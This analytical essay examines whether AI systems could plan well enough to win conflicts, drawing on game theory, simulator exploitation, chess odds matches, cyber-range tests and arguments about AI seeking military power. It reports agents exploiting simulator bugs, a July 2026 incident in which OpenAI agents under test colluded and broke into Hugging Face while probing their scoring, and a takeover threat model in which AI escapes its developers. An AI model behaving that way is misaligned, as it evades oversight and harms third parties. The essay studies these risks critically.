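Both sides do best if both hold back. But if a side thinks the other will hold back with probability *r*, its expected payoff is 0.4*r* from restraint and 0.1 + 0.2*r* from total war, so restraint is better only if *r* is above one half. Focal points provide that confidence, and they usually depend on the two sides being similar. For example, each side spares the other's cities because it has cities of its own. AI systems might have no civilians or territory for an opponent to spare, and their data centres may be inside human cities.

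To address these problems, Goldstein suggests better measurement of what AI systems can do, limits on how fast they improve, and trade that would give both sides something to lose. He also suggests giving AI systems a territory or a place in democratic institutions. To provide the missing focal points, he revives the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 idea of publishing a price list, which could match each human city with a particular group of computers.

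One objection is that AI systems have no government, so they could not act as one side. Goldstein replies that they might form one, or fight a civil war without one. But scattered systems that can fight may still be unable to make a promise for all the others. If so, a bargain would be even harder to reach, and a two-player model may not fit the conflict. One of Goldstein's remedies is to use many different designs so that AI systems cannot easily cooperate, which would make this problem worse.

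His argument about measurement is weaker than it looks, because humans can examine an AI system in ways that an army can't examine a foreign general. The researchers who defeated KataGo could play against a copy of it as often as they liked. A system that understood the purpose of such a test might hide its strength, but humans would still start with more information than most enemies have about each other. The lack of focal points also seems less certain than the other problems. Large data centres and power stations are few, conspicuous and valuable to both sides, which are the qualities Schelling looked for in a limit.

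The argument about shifting power is the strongest of the three, since it works even if both sides know all the facts. But if AI systems improved as suddenly as Goldstein fears, the model might apply only briefly, because AI systems would be roughly as powerful as humanity for only a short time before one side no longer needed to bargain. His proposed limit on the speed of improvement would extend that period, but it would have to be imposed early, while humans could still enforce it without the AI systems' consent.

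## Planning without a rulebook or an accurate simulator

An agent can choose sensibly between threats, bargains and attacks only if it can predict what each will lead to. The programs that beat the best players at Go, poker and Stratego had a great advantage because their developers gave them the complete rules and they could play millions of practice games at very little cost.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains why researchers rely so heavily on games. Games take little computing power to simulate and often run faster than real time, and their designers have spent years refining the scoring and the balance between players. Researchers who model a war have none of these advantages.

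### What a war does not provide

No war has a complete set of rules. A simulator based on the Allied air attacks of January 1943 would have been badly wrong by the Battle of the Bismarck Sea in March, because aircrews had since learned to attack from very low altitude.

Real conflict also has no fixed set of actions like the legal moves in Stratego, so an enemy can do something the planner never listed. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) points out that this affects even vehicle and aircraft maintenance. Enemies change circumstances in ways that are sometimes impossible to foresee, so a maintenance schedule learned from past records may no longer fit.

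Chess players agree on who has won, but a commander who takes a town and loses half his force may have succeeded or failed, depending on what his government wanted. Somebody has to turn such aims into numbers before an agent can train on them. In the US Army prototype for small-unit planning, a squad could earn about as many points by creeping towards the enemy as by completing its mission.

Finally, an agent can't learn to win wars by trial and error in real ones, and the few wars on record involved different weapons, places and people. The agent therefore has to do most of its practice in a simulator, and its plans can be no more reliable than the simulator's forecasts.

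### How a planner exploits errors in its simulator

Suppose a military staff has to get a supply column across a river by morning. A program proposes plans, a simulator forecasts each plan's chance of success, and the program picks the plan with the highest forecast. Suppose also that every ordinary plan has a 70 per cent chance of success and that the simulator forecasts this correctly.

One plan in a hundred, however, relies on a bug in the simulator that lets loaded trucks drive through deep water at road speed. The simulator gives such a plan a 95 per cent chance of success, but its real chance is 10 per cent. If the program examines *n* plans, the chance that at least one is flawed is 1 − 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>, and the program will always choose a flawed plan over an ordinary one.

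| Plans examined | Chance that the chosen plan is flawed | Average forecast for the chosen plan | Average real success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 70% | 69% |
| 10 | 10% | 72% | 64% |
| 100 | 63% | 86% | 32% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 95% | 10% |

Although the simulator is right about 99 plans in 100, a program that searches for the highest forecast will tend to choose a plan the simulator overrates. More computing power can therefore lead it to a plan with a higher forecast but a worse result. A longer search also finds better plans among those the simulator forecasts correctly, so it won't always do harm, but the forecast for the chosen plan will still tend to be too high.

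A second simulator can help if the program scores each plan by the lower of the two forecasts, because a flawed plan then gets a high score only when both simulators are wrong about it. If their errors are independent, that happens to one plan in 10,000, and the chance of choosing a flawed plan from 1,000 falls to about 10 per cent. But two simulators based on the same data or doctrine will share many of their errors, so the second adds little protection.

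Agents do find such errors. In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a neural network to imitate the video game Doom, in which monsters throw fireballs at the player, and trained an agent inside the imitation. As Dharna and colleagues recount, the agent learned to move in a way that kept the monsters from shooting and made fireballs vanish as they formed. This worked only because of errors in the imitation, and Ha and Schmidhuber warned that such a strategy would fail in the real game.

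Hand-written simulators have similar problems. In a simulated hide-and-seek experiment, the seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter, because the physics code let them push themselves along without touching the ground. The hiders learned to get rid of ramps by forcing them through the walls. The researchers fixed some of these errors after watching the agents use them, but an army may not notice an error in its simulator until an operation fails.

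A surprising plan may also be a good one. When AlphaGo played its 37th move in the second game against Lee Sedol, some Go players thought the operator had made a mistake, but the move helped AlphaGo win. In 2020, DARPA started a programme called Gamebreaker. According to Wood and colleagues, it had AI systems search commercial war games for imbalances and exploitable rules, in the hope of finding strategies that human commanders might overlook. But the weakness that a strategy exploits may exist only in the game. Anyone can test a strange move in Go by playing it out, whereas a strange military plan may not get a real test until it is used in battle.

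The enemy is also part of the simulator. If the simulated enemy is too weak, the forecasts will be too high, as they were for the bomber plans that Huang and colleagues tested.

### Explanations that nobody has listed

Some scholars of war think better simulators would not solve the problem. In *We'll Never Have a Model of an AI Major-General* (2023), Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen argue that command depends on abduction, inferring the best explanation for incomplete and puzzling evidence. Machine learning relies on induction, or generalising from past cases. Hunter and Bowen hold that neither can replace the other, so more data and computing power will not produce a machine that can command.

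For example, if an enemy's guns fall silent, a program might assign probabilities to three explanations: the guns are moving (0.5), they have run out of shells (0.3), or they are waiting for a better target (0.2). When new evidence arrives, the program multiplies each probability by how likely the evidence would be under that explanation, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

But the gun crews may have stopped because they have arranged a local truce. That explanation isn't on the list, so its probability stays at 0 whatever the evidence. If soldiers then walk into the open unarmed, and this is equally unlikely under all three listed explanations, the program's probabilities stay at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A programmer can add "none of the above" to the list, which would warn the commander that something is wrong but wouldn't identify the truce.

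The objection is strong against systems that choose among possibilities fixed in advance, as Ataraxos does when it guesses an opponent's pieces. It is weaker against language models, which can suggest a truce even if nobody listed it as a possibility. Experiments can measure whether language models suggest the right explanation often enough to be useful, which an argument about types of logic can't settle.

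### Prediction without data or judgement

Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay make a more limited argument in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022). They treat AI as a way to make prediction cheaper, and argue that a prediction is useful only to someone who has good data and clear judgement about what to do with it. By judgement they mean knowing which outcomes matter and how much.

In the formula for planning under chance, Σ *p*(*s*) × *u*(*a*, *s*), the probabilities *p* come from prediction and the values *u* come from judgement. Suppose a program correctly estimates a 30 per cent chance that the enemy will shell a village tonight. If evacuating the village does 1 unit of harm, the commander should evacuate when shelling the occupied village would do more than about 3.3 units, because 0.3 × 3.3 is about 1. He has to judge how large one harm is compared with the other, and a more accurate forecast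 would not help him do that.

Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect AI to help most with routine work such as logistics, where armies have plenty of data and agree on what they want, and least with strategy and command. They also expect enemies to respond by corrupting each other's data and making judgement harder, which would make people more important in war.

The US Air Force's planning experiments fit this account, since the best tool worked on a defined problem with data its makers had prepared. But the argument doesn't show that people plan better than machines when data is poor. Human commanders also lack an accurate simulator and misread unclear orders and false reports, so an agent that plans badly in such conditions could still plan better than its opponent.

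### Language models as stand-ins for people

If the simulator includes the enemy, a person or a program has to play him. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that language models will ever do this as well as expert players. She is writing about matrix wargames, in which players propose any action they like and argue why it should work, and the group or an umpire decides what happens. These games have no list of legal moves for a program to search.

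Cohen says that professional wargames exist to examine how people make decisions, and that who wins often matters less than how the players reached the outcome. People have grudges and loyalties, want to survive, and forget things. A language model can draw on far more information than any real official would remember, which Cohen considers a disadvantage because it makes the model less like the person it represents. She adds that nobody has shown that a model will keep a secret when the game requires it.

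Her objection is about realism, so a language model could fail her test and still be a formidable opponent. But realism matters for planning, because if the simulated enemy never forgets an order and never refuses to work with a rival, the planning program will tune its plans to an enemy unlike any real one. Cohen relies mostly on her knowledge of the field and offers no measured comparison. The earlier finding that language models can be more aggressive than human experts in a simulated crisis gives her some support.

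*Playing the Adversary* (2026), from the National Security Institute at George Mason University, describes a wargame in which an AI system played Russia in an Arctic conflict against people playing NATO countries. Each turn, the system had to weigh its objectives against one another and produce a single national decision, within limits meant to reflect Russia's real strategic constraints. It wasn't asked to imitate individual officials, so the designers didn't have to simulate traits such as a general's bad memory. But real national decisions come out of arguments between people with grudges and bad memories, so this design leaves out part of what Cohen wants wargames to study.

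### Turning written rules into a simulator

Where rules exist in writing, a language model can build the simulator itself. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, at Google DeepMind, tested this on ten games, four of which they had invented so that no model could have seen them before. The system works in four steps:

1. It receives the rules in ordinary language and the records of five sample games.
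2. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, writes a program that lists the legal moves, works out the effect of each and recognises when the game is over and who has won. The researchers call this program a code world model.
3. Automatic tests compare the program's predictions with the sample games. The language model corrects the errors until every test passes or it has used up its attempts.
4. Monte Carlo tree search uses the finished program to look ahead, with 1,000 simulations before every move.

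The researchers compared this system with Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its own moves. The system did as well or better in nine of the ten games and won more often in all five games without hidden information, so the same language model was evidently much more useful for writing code than for choosing moves. In those five games, the system was also competitive against a search program that had the true rules, so the generated rules were good enough to plan with.

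In games with hidden information, the language model also has to write code that guesses what the player can't see. The sample games included the hidden cards at first. Lehrach and colleagues then removed them, which made the task closer to real intelligence work. The guesses became less accurate, but the system still matched or beat Gemini choosing moves directly. One reason may be that Gemini was a weak opponent in some of these games.

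Gin rummy was the main failure. After 500 attempts, the generated program still predicted less than 80 per cent of test moves correctly, apparently because scoring a hand takes several connected steps. The system still beat Gemini, but Lehrach and colleagues attribute this to Gemini's poor play, including the games it forfeited. The failure is discouraging because a campaign is much more complex than a card game with a few pages of rules.

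*Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) develops the same approach with smaller models. It states that search produces strong play from such a program if the program has the rules right.

### A missing rule

A program can pass every test and still implement a game's rules incorrectly. To show this, Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, designed a small war game in which the side with more material wins if the game reaches its maximum length. This rule decides only 2.5 per cent of games between players who move at random, but about half of the games between competent players.

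Aguilar Martín left the rule out of the description he gave to the language model. The resulting program predicted every move in a sample of random games and was right about more than 98 per cent of the positions that came up in its own planning. But when a planner using a program without the rule played one that had the true rules, it scored only 40 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent for an even match, and lost 1.6 games for every one it won.

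He estimates the danger of a missing rule as

*c* × (1 − *r*)<sup>*N*</sup>

where *c* is how much the missing rule lowers the planner's score, *r* is the chance that a random game triggers the rule, and *N* is the number of random games in the test. In this example *c* is 0.091 and *r* is 0.025. A test with five games misses the rule 88 per cent of the time, and a test with 100 games misses it 8 per cent of the time. If a rule came up only once in 10,000 random games, even a test with 1,000 games would miss it 90 per cent of the time.

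The language models Aguilar Martín tested, from OpenAI's GPT-5 series, did not infer the missing rule even when he included examples in which it had decided the game. They could translate a rule into code if someone told them about it. This seems to support Hunter and Bowen, although the evidence comes from one author and a game he designed to produce the failure. He found no such gap in small games with complete descriptions.

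Aguilar Martín also found a better test. In another game, a faulty program made no errors when tested on 2,000 random games, then lost every game it played. When he replaced one of the random games with a game played by a reliable planner, the test revealed the fault, because a good player reaches the situations that matter. The military equivalent would be a realistic exercise against a skilled opponent. But he could check each prediction against the true rules, while no exercise can show exactly what would have happened in a war.

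### Language models in game tournaments

Public tournaments test language models that choose their own moves. In August 2025, Google's Kaggle Game Arena held a chess tournament for eight general-purpose models, and OpenAI's o3 won the final 4–0 against xAI's Grok 4. One model lost its match because it kept attempting illegal moves, even though the rules of chess appear in many documents that models train on.

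Such tournaments are useful for comparing models, though the results date quickly as new models appear. They provide less evidence about planning without a rulebook, because chess has fixed rules and both players can see the whole board. The models also played only each other, and a specialised chess program on a phone would have beaten them all.

### Discovering the rules by experiment

ARC-AGI-3 is a more relevant test because players aren't given the rules. It consists of small interactive puzzle games, all of which people can solve. Players have to try things out to learn what the controls do and what counts as success.

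When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.5 per cent, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. In July the foundation reported a score of 30 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. On 3 September it reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The two scores come from different harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test, giving the model information about the game and sending back its actions. The lower score comes from the foundation's standard harness, which works the same way for every company's model. The higher score comes from a harness with OpenAI-designed features that manage what information the model keeps from its earlier steps. The standard score is the right one for comparing models, while the higher score shows what the model can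 do with software made for it, which is how an army or a company would probably use it.

Either way, the rise from 0.5 per cent in six months is strong evidence that AI systems can work out rules that nobody has given them. It seems to conflict with Aguilar Martín's result, but the difference probably has two causes. GPT-6 Astra is newer than the models he tested, and a player in ARC-AGI-3 can run experiments, whereas his models only received records of games. A player who suspects that a button opens a door can learn more by pressing it than by reading records of games in which nobody did.

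An agent in a war could also experiment, for example by sending a patrol to see how the enemy reacts. But each experiment takes time or gets people killed, and the enemy learns something from it. The enemy can also fake its reaction to mislead the agent. It can even change its behavior once the agent begins to understand it, whereas the rules in ARC-AGI-3 don't change in response to what a player learns.

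### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested agents on longer tasks in simulated company networks. Attacking one of these networks, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take human experts about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview finished 22 steps on average, and the next best model finished 16. A later version completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

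AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted attack route. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, but on 1 December it announced that two had.

| Simulated network | Model | Completed attacks | Active defenders |
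|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | None |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | Automated protection only |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | Automated protection only |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | Automated protection only |

The figure for GPT-6 Astra leaves out one run. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated technical fault cut that run short.

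These attacks required long plans. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI gave the models a goal but no instructions for reaching it. The models formed theories about how parts of the network worked, designed experiments to test those theories and built their own tools, which is better evidence of planning without a rulebook than any board game can provide.

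The conditions were also easier than they might sound. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup mistake let them start further inside the network than AISI intended. Some common protections were off too, and the network was small and had no real users.

Above all, nobody fought back. The Last Ones had no defenders, and an agent wasn't penalised for actions that would have set off an alarm. Zero Energy had automatic protection, but no person or AI system investigated alerts or changed the defences during the attack. The network was more like the courier's snowy road than the road with the robber, because its many unknowns didn't change in response to the agent's plan.

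A defender who responds can make a long plan much harder to complete. If each of 32 steps has a 5 per cent chance of alerting someone who then stops the attack, an agent that could otherwise complete every step would succeed only 0.95<sup>32</sup> = 19 per cent of the time. At 2 per cent per step, it would succeed 52 per cent of the time. These figures are only illustrative. A careful agent might avoid attention, and a busy security team might ignore the alert.

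In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the results do not show that a model could evade a capable security team. But many organisations have no such team, and he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

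### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents taking part in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and data. In August, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its *Brief independent investigation* of their behaviour. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

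Cohen cites the incident as a reason not to trust language models in wargames, since a model that breaks the rules when it can't complete a task may also break a wargame's rules. METR's account gives that worry some support. It concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test would score them, more than to steal the answers. Like the agents in the Doom imitation, they focused on the system that was judging them, but this time they entered somebody else's computers in the process.

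For planning against opponents, the agents' coordination matters more than their motive. Earlier game-playing programs worked alone or in teams their developers had designed, whereas these agents organised themselves in large numbers, outside any simulator and without permission. An army could be badly mistaken if it assumes that separate agents won't start working together.

The incident is weaker evidence about how well agents plan against people who respond. METR's figures cover how many agents took part and how much they communicated, but not how often the agents changed their plans after a defender acted against them or how often the new plans worked. A single incident also isn't enough to estimate a success rate.

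## Does better planning decide conflicts?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so while working on a narrow task. Turchin and Denkenberger argue in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI* (2018) that a system with far-reaching goals would go much further and try to acquire the means to win a war, because those means would help it achieve almost anything else. Part of their argument is that a better planner can overcome opponents who start with more resources.

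### An argument that AI would seek military power

The argument has five steps:

1. An AI system whose goals cover the whole Earth, or have no limit in space or time, will have rivals. These include its own developers, who could switch it off, as well as governments, other teams building AI, and other AI systems.
2. Overcoming rivals is a useful step towards almost any such goal.
3. Skill at strategic planning may matter more than weapons in overcoming them.
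4. Strategic games measure this skill, and AI systems already beat people at chess and Go.
5. Advanced AI systems would therefore tend to acquire military capability.

The second step builds on work by Steve Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that AI systems with very different goals would develop the same "basic drives", such as preserving themselves and gathering resources. For example, a system built to make as many paperclips as possible can't make any once it is switched off, and it can make more if it has more metal. Nobody has to program these drives in, because survival and resources are useful for many different goals.

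Turchin and Denkenberger define military capability very broadly, as anything that can kill an opponent or change the opponent's will without negotiation, including hacking and propaganda. This makes their conclusion easier to reach, since a system that learns to break into computers already has some military capability by this definition.

An earlier version of the claim that better planning decides conflicts appears in Stanisław Lem's 1959 novel *The Investigation*, where a character predicts that the Cold War will become a contest between two strategic computers. He says a machine that can look ten moves ahead "always wins against one which sees eight or nine moves ahead". He therefore expects each computer to demand to be made bigger, and governments to have to obey, because a parliament that debated the cost would give the other side the lead.

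Turchin and Denkenberger argue that skill at a game helps in war only if it generalises to situations the game doesn't contain, because many wars were won by breaking the rules that earlier wars had followed. They add that a program with superhuman results at Go might still fail as an army commander.

### Which goals make force useful

The first step applies only to far-reaching goals. A system that plans next month's deliveries for a supermarket chain has no reason to fight a foreign government. Turchin and Denkenberger reply that a system without ambitions to dominate would have little effect on world events and can be ignored. This is doubtful, because many companies and institutions have had a large effect on world events without trying to dominate.

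A better argument is that competition would select for military goals, because a system that doesn't adopt them, at least for a while, will lose to one that does. Civilians similarly put on uniforms in wartime, but most never become soldiers because an army protects them. An AI system protected by a state might not need to arm itself either.

Defenders of the argument can also point out that a limited task doesn't guarantee limited methods. Suppose the delivery system has a 99 per cent chance of meeting its schedule, and taking over a rival's trucks would raise this to 99.9 per cent. If the system maximises its chance of success, it will take the trucks. Its designers must therefore limit its methods as well as its task. The Hugging Face incident fits this reply well.

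Even an agent with unlimited goals may do better by trading than by fighting. Turchin and Denkenberger quote a 2016 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, in which rational agents trade and cooperate as long as this gains them more than taking resources by force. For example, suppose trade would bring an agent 40 units, while a war would cost it 30 and bring 100 if it won. With a probability *p* of winning, war is the better choice only if

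100*p* − 30 > 40

or *p* > 0.7. Better planning might raise *p* above this threshold, but the other side could then offer better terms. If it offered 50, the threshold would rise to 0.8. The two sides could still fail to agree, for the reasons Goldstein gives in his account of bargaining between AI systems and humans.

An agent might arm to get a better deal, without intending to fight. In the same example, if its chance of winning rose from 0.7 to 0.9, war would be worth 60 to it instead of 40, so it could refuse any deal worth less than 60. Turchin and Denkenberger make this point about bargaining power, and it is probably their strongest reply to the objection from trade.

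Arming also makes enemies. Even those who argue that AI systems would converge on military power say that a system that turned on its developers early would have to escape and improve itself at the same time, while one that worked with its developers would face fewer obstacles. They conclude that a military project whose AI cooperates with its owners would take the lead. The same reasoning gives a weak system a good reason not to seek military power of its own. Nobody has yet observed an AI system with open-ended, long-term goals choosing between trade and force, so the claim that such systems would converge on military power remains conjecture.

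### Chess with missing pieces

There is much better evidence on whether skill can make up for a lack of resources. In chess, a stronger player can give a weaker one "odds" by starting without some pieces. Chess programs now play far better than any person, so odds games against people show how much missing material their extra skill can make up for.

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal describes playing the chess engine Stockfish with some of its pieces removed. He estimated his own rating at about 1,100 and Stockfish's at about 3,550, a gap that gives the weaker player practically no chance in a normal game. When Stockfish played without its queen, he lost only one game in ten. When it played without a rook, he needed about 50 games to win one.

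He exchanged pieces whenever he could. By the usual count, a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, so he began the queen-odds games with 39 points against 30, or 30 per cent more. Once both sides had exchanged all their knights and bishops, he had 27 against 18, or 50 per cent more. Equal exchanges favour the larger force in the same way under Lanchester's square law, which is why being outnumbered is such a large disadvantage in that model.

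Stockfish was a poor test of what a planner can do from a losing position, because it looks for the best move against perfect replies. A player who is a queen down loses to perfect replies whatever he does, so he can only hope for mistakes. The team behind Leela Chess Zero, a free chess program, has trained special versions to provoke such mistakes. According to Lichess, the website where they play, these versions avoid exchanges even when this objectively worsens their position, and steer towards pawn structures that people have seldom met.

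| Leela's handicap | Opponent | Opponent's rating | Opponent's time | Leela's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | David Navara, March 2024 | About 2,670 | Mostly 3 min + 2 s per move | 3 of 10 |
| Knight | Awonder Liang, December 2024 | About 2,670 | Mostly 3 min + 2 s | 9.5 of 14 |
| Knight | Joel Benjamin, January 2025 | 2,473 | 60 min + 30 s | 3.5 of 8 |
| Knight | Fabiano Caruana, January 2025 | About 2,800 | 3 min + 2 s | 8.5 of 9 |
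| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura, mid-2025 | About 2,800 | 3 min + 2 s | 9.5 of 14 |
| Rook | 17 players in Jerusalem, November 2025 | Average of 2,166 | 90 min + 30 s | 22 of 31 |
| Queen for a knight | Jeffery Xiong, March 2026 | Over 2,700 (blitz) | 3 min + 1 s | 14 of 34 |

A win counts as one point and a draw as half. Most of these figures come from the people who run the program, but the games are public. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025) quotes the result of that match from Leela's operator, the grandmaster Larry Kaufman. Kaufman also gives Caruana's score in the same discussion. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that Nakamura had earlier lost 14–2 at knight odds and was surprised that an extra rook didn't help him more.

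In fast games, then, better play can outweigh a missing rook, even against some of the best players in the world. In the last row of the table, Leela gave up its queen and its opponent gave up a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games with the same odds and time limit, and only Xiong came out ahead.

Leela does worse at piece odds in slow games. Benjamin, whose rating is well below Caruana's, won his match by two wins to one with five draws. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) compares the two speeds at rook odds. Leela performed at a rating of 2,909 in fast games against top grandmasters, but at only 2,321 in Jerusalem, where its opponents had at least 90 minutes each. Leela moved quickly in both cases, so most of the difference probably comes from its opponents' extra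 time. This gap may somewhat overstate the effect, since many of the Jerusalem players were teenagers who were probably stronger than their ratings. An earlier post by the Leela team, *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*, notes that extra time helps the weaker player much more than the stronger one.

The team estimates that, with long thinking times, a player needs a rating of about 2,600, the level of a strong grandmaster, to match a superhuman opponent at knight odds, and about 2,400 at rook odds. A knight is worth 3 of the 39 points of material, so a strong grandmaster can match the superhuman opponent with about 8 per cent more material, given enough time to use it well. Using it well requires very accurate play, and no one in Jerusalem won a game with an accuracy below 97 per cent, as measured by Stockfish.

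The matches also give some evidence on whether skill generalises. Leela played Navara using its ordinary network, with a setting that made it avoid draws. It played Liang, whose rating was almost the same, using a network trained for odds games. In the games at three minutes each, Leela scored 1.5 out of 6 against Navara and 8 out of 10 against Liang, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that the odds network had also won 14 of 18 games at 15 minutes each against another grandmaster, Aleksandr Lenderman. These samples are small, but they suggest that removing one knight was enough to make a superhuman program's training a poor fit. A war can differ from earlier wars by much more than that. However, the rapid rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that newer AI systems adapt to unfamiliar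 rules much better than specialised game programs do.

### How the chess comparison can mislead

Real conflicts can involve recruitment, hidden information, new technology and betrayal, all of which are absent from chess. titotal lists the last three among the features that favour the more intelligent side. A planner in a real conflict can also choose when to begin. Leela has to start every game in the odds matches without a knight, but an AI system that expected to lose an open conflict could keep quiet until the balance had shifted. Defenders of the argument are right that the odds matches cannot rule this out.

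Chess also favours the planner more than war does in other ways. Both players see the whole board, every move works as intended, and Leela can calculate the results of its moves without error. The odds versions of Leela had also played more than a million games by December 2025, which gave the team extensive evidence about how people make mistakes. An agent planning a first war against humanity would have no comparable evidence.

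The difference in resources might also be much greater than the queen given up in an odds match. titotal points out that an AI system people discovered early could face all the world's armies while still depending on people for electricity and hardware. He adds that people might win with the help of a less intelligent AI system that they could control. No odds match has tested the effect of such help, because the human players were not allowed to use a computer.

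The matches therefore support the general claim that planning can substitute for resources, but they don't show how much it could do so in war. The historical evidence is also inconclusive. In *AI and International Security*, a study from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) observe that general advances in technology and long-run economic strength have often affected the balance of power more than particular weapons did. This agrees with Turchin and Denkenberger that weapons are not all that matters, but it attributes much of the effect to resources, which a clever plan cannot quickly replace.

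### Friction and chance

Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian general who fought against Napoleon, used "friction" to mean everything that makes real war harder than war on paper. In *On War* (1832), he compares a commander to a traveller who expects an easy journey before nightfall, then finds no fresh horses, bad roads and hills. Each delay is small, but any of the many people in an army can cause one.

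Turchin and Denkenberger cite Clausewitz's view that war is always harder than expected. They think a superintelligent system could allow for this, but one that was still developing and short of time might not. Their view is reasonable for difficulties that are predictable on average. A planner who knows that convoys usually arrive three hours late can start them three hours early, but can't know in advance which truck will break down on the only bridge.

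Chance of this kind limits what even a perfect planner can achieve. Suppose an army can cross a river at three places, and the weather makes the chances of success 50, 60 and 70 per cent. The best planner picks the third crossing and still fails three times in ten. A staff that chose at random would succeed 60 per cent of the time, so perfect planning adds only ten percentage points.

Small advantages can still add up. A side with a 55 per cent chance of winning each battle has an 84 per cent chance of winning most of 101 independent battles, but only a 57 per cent chance of winning most of three. This is why it takes thousands of hands to show that a poker program is better than its opponents. A long war of many small engagements would therefore favour the better planner much more than a war decided by a single landing. But battles in a real war aren't independent, and an early defeat can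 destroy the forces that the planner needs later.

Forecasts also get worse the further ahead they extend. Suppose scouts can locate an enemy column to within 1 km, the error doubles every day, and a forecast is useless once the error reaches 16 km. The forecast is then useful for four days. Scouts who are ten times as accurate extend that to only 7.3 days. Looking further ahead in chess also has diminishing returns, but a chess program can search another move ahead with more computation. More computation can't supply missing facts about an enemy.

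Pruet and colleagues make the best case for Lem's view that planning one more move ahead can be decisive. They point out that some operations contain traps, which are moves that look attractive until the planner examines enough later steps. A change to an army's supply routes, for example, might save time at first but leave the troops stranded later. A side that plans just far enough ahead to see such traps can set them for an opponent that plans one step less and will walk into them. A small difference in planning depth could therefore have a sudden, large effect.

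This mechanism is plausible, but they report no measured case of it in war. A real trap must also work despite friction. If each of ten steps goes as planned 90 per cent of the time, the whole sequence works only 35 per cent of the time (0.9<sup>10</sup> = 0.35). The trap may still be worth trying. If success gains 10 and failure loses 2, the average gain is 0.35 × 10 − 0.65 × 2 = 2.2. A good planner can also change course when a step fails. Friction therefore weakens the claim that the deeper planner always wins, but it doesn't make planning pointless.

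Someone also has to carry the plan out. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on armed forces depends mainly on how well they absorb it. An army that can't use the technology, he argued, won't benefit from it, however much is available. This objection is weaker for a conflict fought entirely through software, where the planner may be able to carry out its own plans.

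### When the rival plans just as well

Lem's character imagined a computer on each side. In chess, the closest equivalent is the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship, a 100-game match between the two strongest programs of the season. Sadler's *The TCEC20 Computer Chess Superfinal* describes one between Stockfish and Leela. The organisers ordered the openings from most balanced to most lopsided. Each program won five of the first 70 games, and the other 60 were draws. Stockfish then won nine of the last 30 and lost three, for a final score of 53–47.

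Only one game in seven had a winner in the first part of the match, compared with two in five once the openings favoured one side. According to figures in the forum discussion *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (2026), the losing finalist has scored between 41 and 48 points in each of the last seven seasons. The better program wins the match over a hundred games but wins far from every game, so even in chess, where there is no friction, the machine that looks slightly further ahead doesn't "always" win.

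The starting position therefore matters more when the planners are similarly skilled. In the two-target game, the values of the targets determine the average result once both sides play their equilibrium strategies. A war between two equally good planners would likewise depend more on resources, allies and luck.

This creates a tension in Turchin and Denkenberger's argument. An AI system has most reason to arm if it has strong rivals, but its planning is least likely to overcome rivals of that kind. If it is far ahead of everyone, its planning may be decisive, but it might then need very little force. They recognise much of this, and suggest that slow progress would produce several AI systems of similar power, which would invest more heavily in destructive weapons because subtler methods would no longer be enough.

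Whether such rivals would exist depends on how close the race is and on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder. Turchin and Denkenberger calculate that if 1,000 teams each succeeded at a random time within one year, the first two would finish only about eight hours apart. They acknowledge that most teams are not trying to build general AI, so the real gap could be much longer. If improvements become easier, the leader pulls away, whereas if they become harder, the others catch up. Experts disagree about which is more likely, so the claim that one system would face no serious rival is also conjecture.

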